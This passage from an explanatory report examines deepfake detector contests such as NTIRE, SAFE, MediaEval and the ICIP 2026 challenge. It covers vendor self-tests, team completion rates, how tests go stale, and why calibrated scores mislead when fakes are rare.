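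The last row is a detector that an individual uploaded to Hugging Face under a name that refers to NTIRE 2026. It scored best overall of the 24 open detectors on Deshmukh and colleagues' main measure, but its AUC of 0.75 is well below the 0.92 of the best entry on the private test in NTIRE's contest on photographs of faces. Deshmukh and colleagues did not check who made the detector or how, so it may not be a leading entry, or an entry at all.

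BitMind, another vendor, tested its own detector on the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.822, higher than the best commercial video detector had reached in December 2024. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, BitMind's detector caught 24% of the fakes. In a set of 100,000 clips containing 100 fakes, it would flag 24 clips correctly and 999 wrongly. The detector also dates from April 2026, so its developers had over a year longer to learn from fakes of this kind than those of the earlier commercial detector.

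### Who enters, and who finishes

A contest can only rank the tools that people enter, and many who sign up never finish. The NTIRE image contest had 511 registrations and 20 valid final entries. Individuals registered but teams submitted the entries, so the 4% ratio of entries to registrations understates the share of people who finished. The nine published teams that Gushchin and colleagues list have 42 members in total. If all 20 teams were of similar size, about 93 people finished, or 18% of those who registered.

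Contests that count teams at both stages give a clearer picture:

| Contest | Teams registered | Teams that finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and Image Processing Cup 2022 | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| RADAR 2026 | more than 60 | about 20 | about a third |
| ImageCLEF 2025 | 193 | 56 | 29% |

The last row comes from *Overview of ImageCLEF 2025* (Ionescu, 2026), which covers a group of contests on medical images and other media, so low completion is not limited to detector contests. Teams with poor early results have the least reason to continue, so the average score of the teams that finish is probably higher than a typical team would get on the same task.

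Companies do enter these contests. The four leading teams in the NTIRE image contest came from Ant Group, Ant International, China Telecom's TeleAI and IntSig. Korshunov and colleagues list team members from Incode Technologies and Reagvis Labs in the DeepID contest on forged identity documents, and Truebees entered the SAFE video contest. Between them, Chandra and colleagues and Deshmukh and colleagues tested commercial detectors from ten organisations. But none of the ten is among the named leading teams in these three contests, though some may have entered under other names or finished lower down.

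A vendor has good reason to avoid open competitions, since a low ranking could drive away customers and its own tests carry no such risk. In May 2026, AI or Not (2026) announced that its detector had caught every fake in a public set of X-rays and wrongly flagged 7.8% of the real ones. All the fakes came from one generator, GPT-4o. In July, AI or Not (2026) reported catching 98% of images from Meta's AI after cropping or tampering. That test included no real images, so a program that labelled every image fake would have scored 100%.

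Organisers could attract more vendors by letting them enter anonymously, as RADAR did with all its teams. Buyers would then learn how well commercial detectors perform as a group, but not which one to buy.

### Keeping the test or replacing it

Tests get out of date as generators change, so organisers have to decide whether to replace them. According to *Synthetic Images*, from the yearly series of multimedia research contests MediaEval, the 2026 contest uses the same data as in 2025, divided in the same way, so that researchers can compare results across the two years. The organisers also put less weight on the ranking and ask teams to analyse their errors and explain how their choice of training data affected the results.

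The drawback is that the organisers released the data in June 2025, according to MediaEval's *Call for Participation*, so developers have had time to add output from the same generators to their training sets. If scores rise in 2026, the detectors may have become better at recognising output from new generators, or they may have been trained on output from these ones.

MediaEval adds a second test on images used in past disinformation campaigns, in the altered versions found on social media. This is closer to real use, but the organisers will measure only the share of fakes caught, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every image. The same is true of AI or Not's second test.

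The organisers of SAFE, NTIRE and ASVspoof build new tests instead. These stay current, but scores from different years are not comparable. If the best AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the detectors may be worse or the fakes harder to detect. Organisers who keep the old winners' code can tell which by running it on the new test. If last year's winner falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and this year's scores 0.85, the new test is much harder and the new detector beats the old one by 0.15. NIST did something similar when it ran backdoor detectors from several rounds on one another's models.

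A third option is to keep the old material and add to it. *AI-GenBench* (2025) has 5,000 images from each of 36 generators, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Developers train a detector on images from generators released before a cut-off date, test it on images from those released later, then move the date forward. Each step gives a new test, and the older tests remain available for comparison. But the images come from public collections, so a detector's earlier training may have included images from the "future" generators.

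Detectors also go out of date, including contest winners, which are usually fixed when the contest closes. BitMind builds its detectors from a contest that never closes, in which some participants supply fakes, others supply detectors, and the test material changes about every four hours. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of these detectors on one set of images and videos from generators that the oldest version had not trained on. Between the oldest and newest versions, AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. The newer versions may have trained on output from these generators, so the gain may reflect fresh training data more than better generalisation. Still, a user who never updated the oldest version would have missed the gain.

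### The ICIP 2026 challenge

A contest held with the International Conference on Image Processing (ICIP) in Tampere, Finland, aimed to "expose the gap between controlled benchmark performance and operational readiness", according to *Beyond Detection*, ICIP's page for the workshop that hosted it on 13 September 2026. The Digital Safety Research Institute, which also ran the SAFE contests, sponsored the contest. Entrants had to detect fake or altered images and mark the altered areas, using hidden data that included images from unseen generators and new kinds of editing. The programme included talks by the leading teams and time for comments from people who use such tools, but the workshop's page gives no scores or winners.

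Many contests already use hidden data and unseen generators. Fewer have required detectors to give calibrated confidence scores, meaning that about 90% of the items scored at 0.9 should be fake. Such scores would help users more than a bare label, but only if users allow for how rare fakes are.

A detector that is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the images are fake will give scores that are far too high on a platform where fakes are rare. Among test images that it scores at 0.9, there are nine fakes for every real one. If one image in 1,000 on the platform is fake, there are 999 real images for every fake, so the odds that an image with this score is fake are 9 to 999, or about 0.9%. The score of 0.9 is therefore about 100 times too high. A user who knows roughly how common fakes are can correct for this, and organisers could help by publishing the share of fakes in the test along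 with each detector's calibration.

Even a well-designed contest of this kind cannot, on its own, measure how much a detector's performance differs between the contest and actual use. Measuring that requires running the same detector, with the same threshold, both in the contest and on the material that a newsroom, bank or platform actually receives, and then finding out which of that material was fake.
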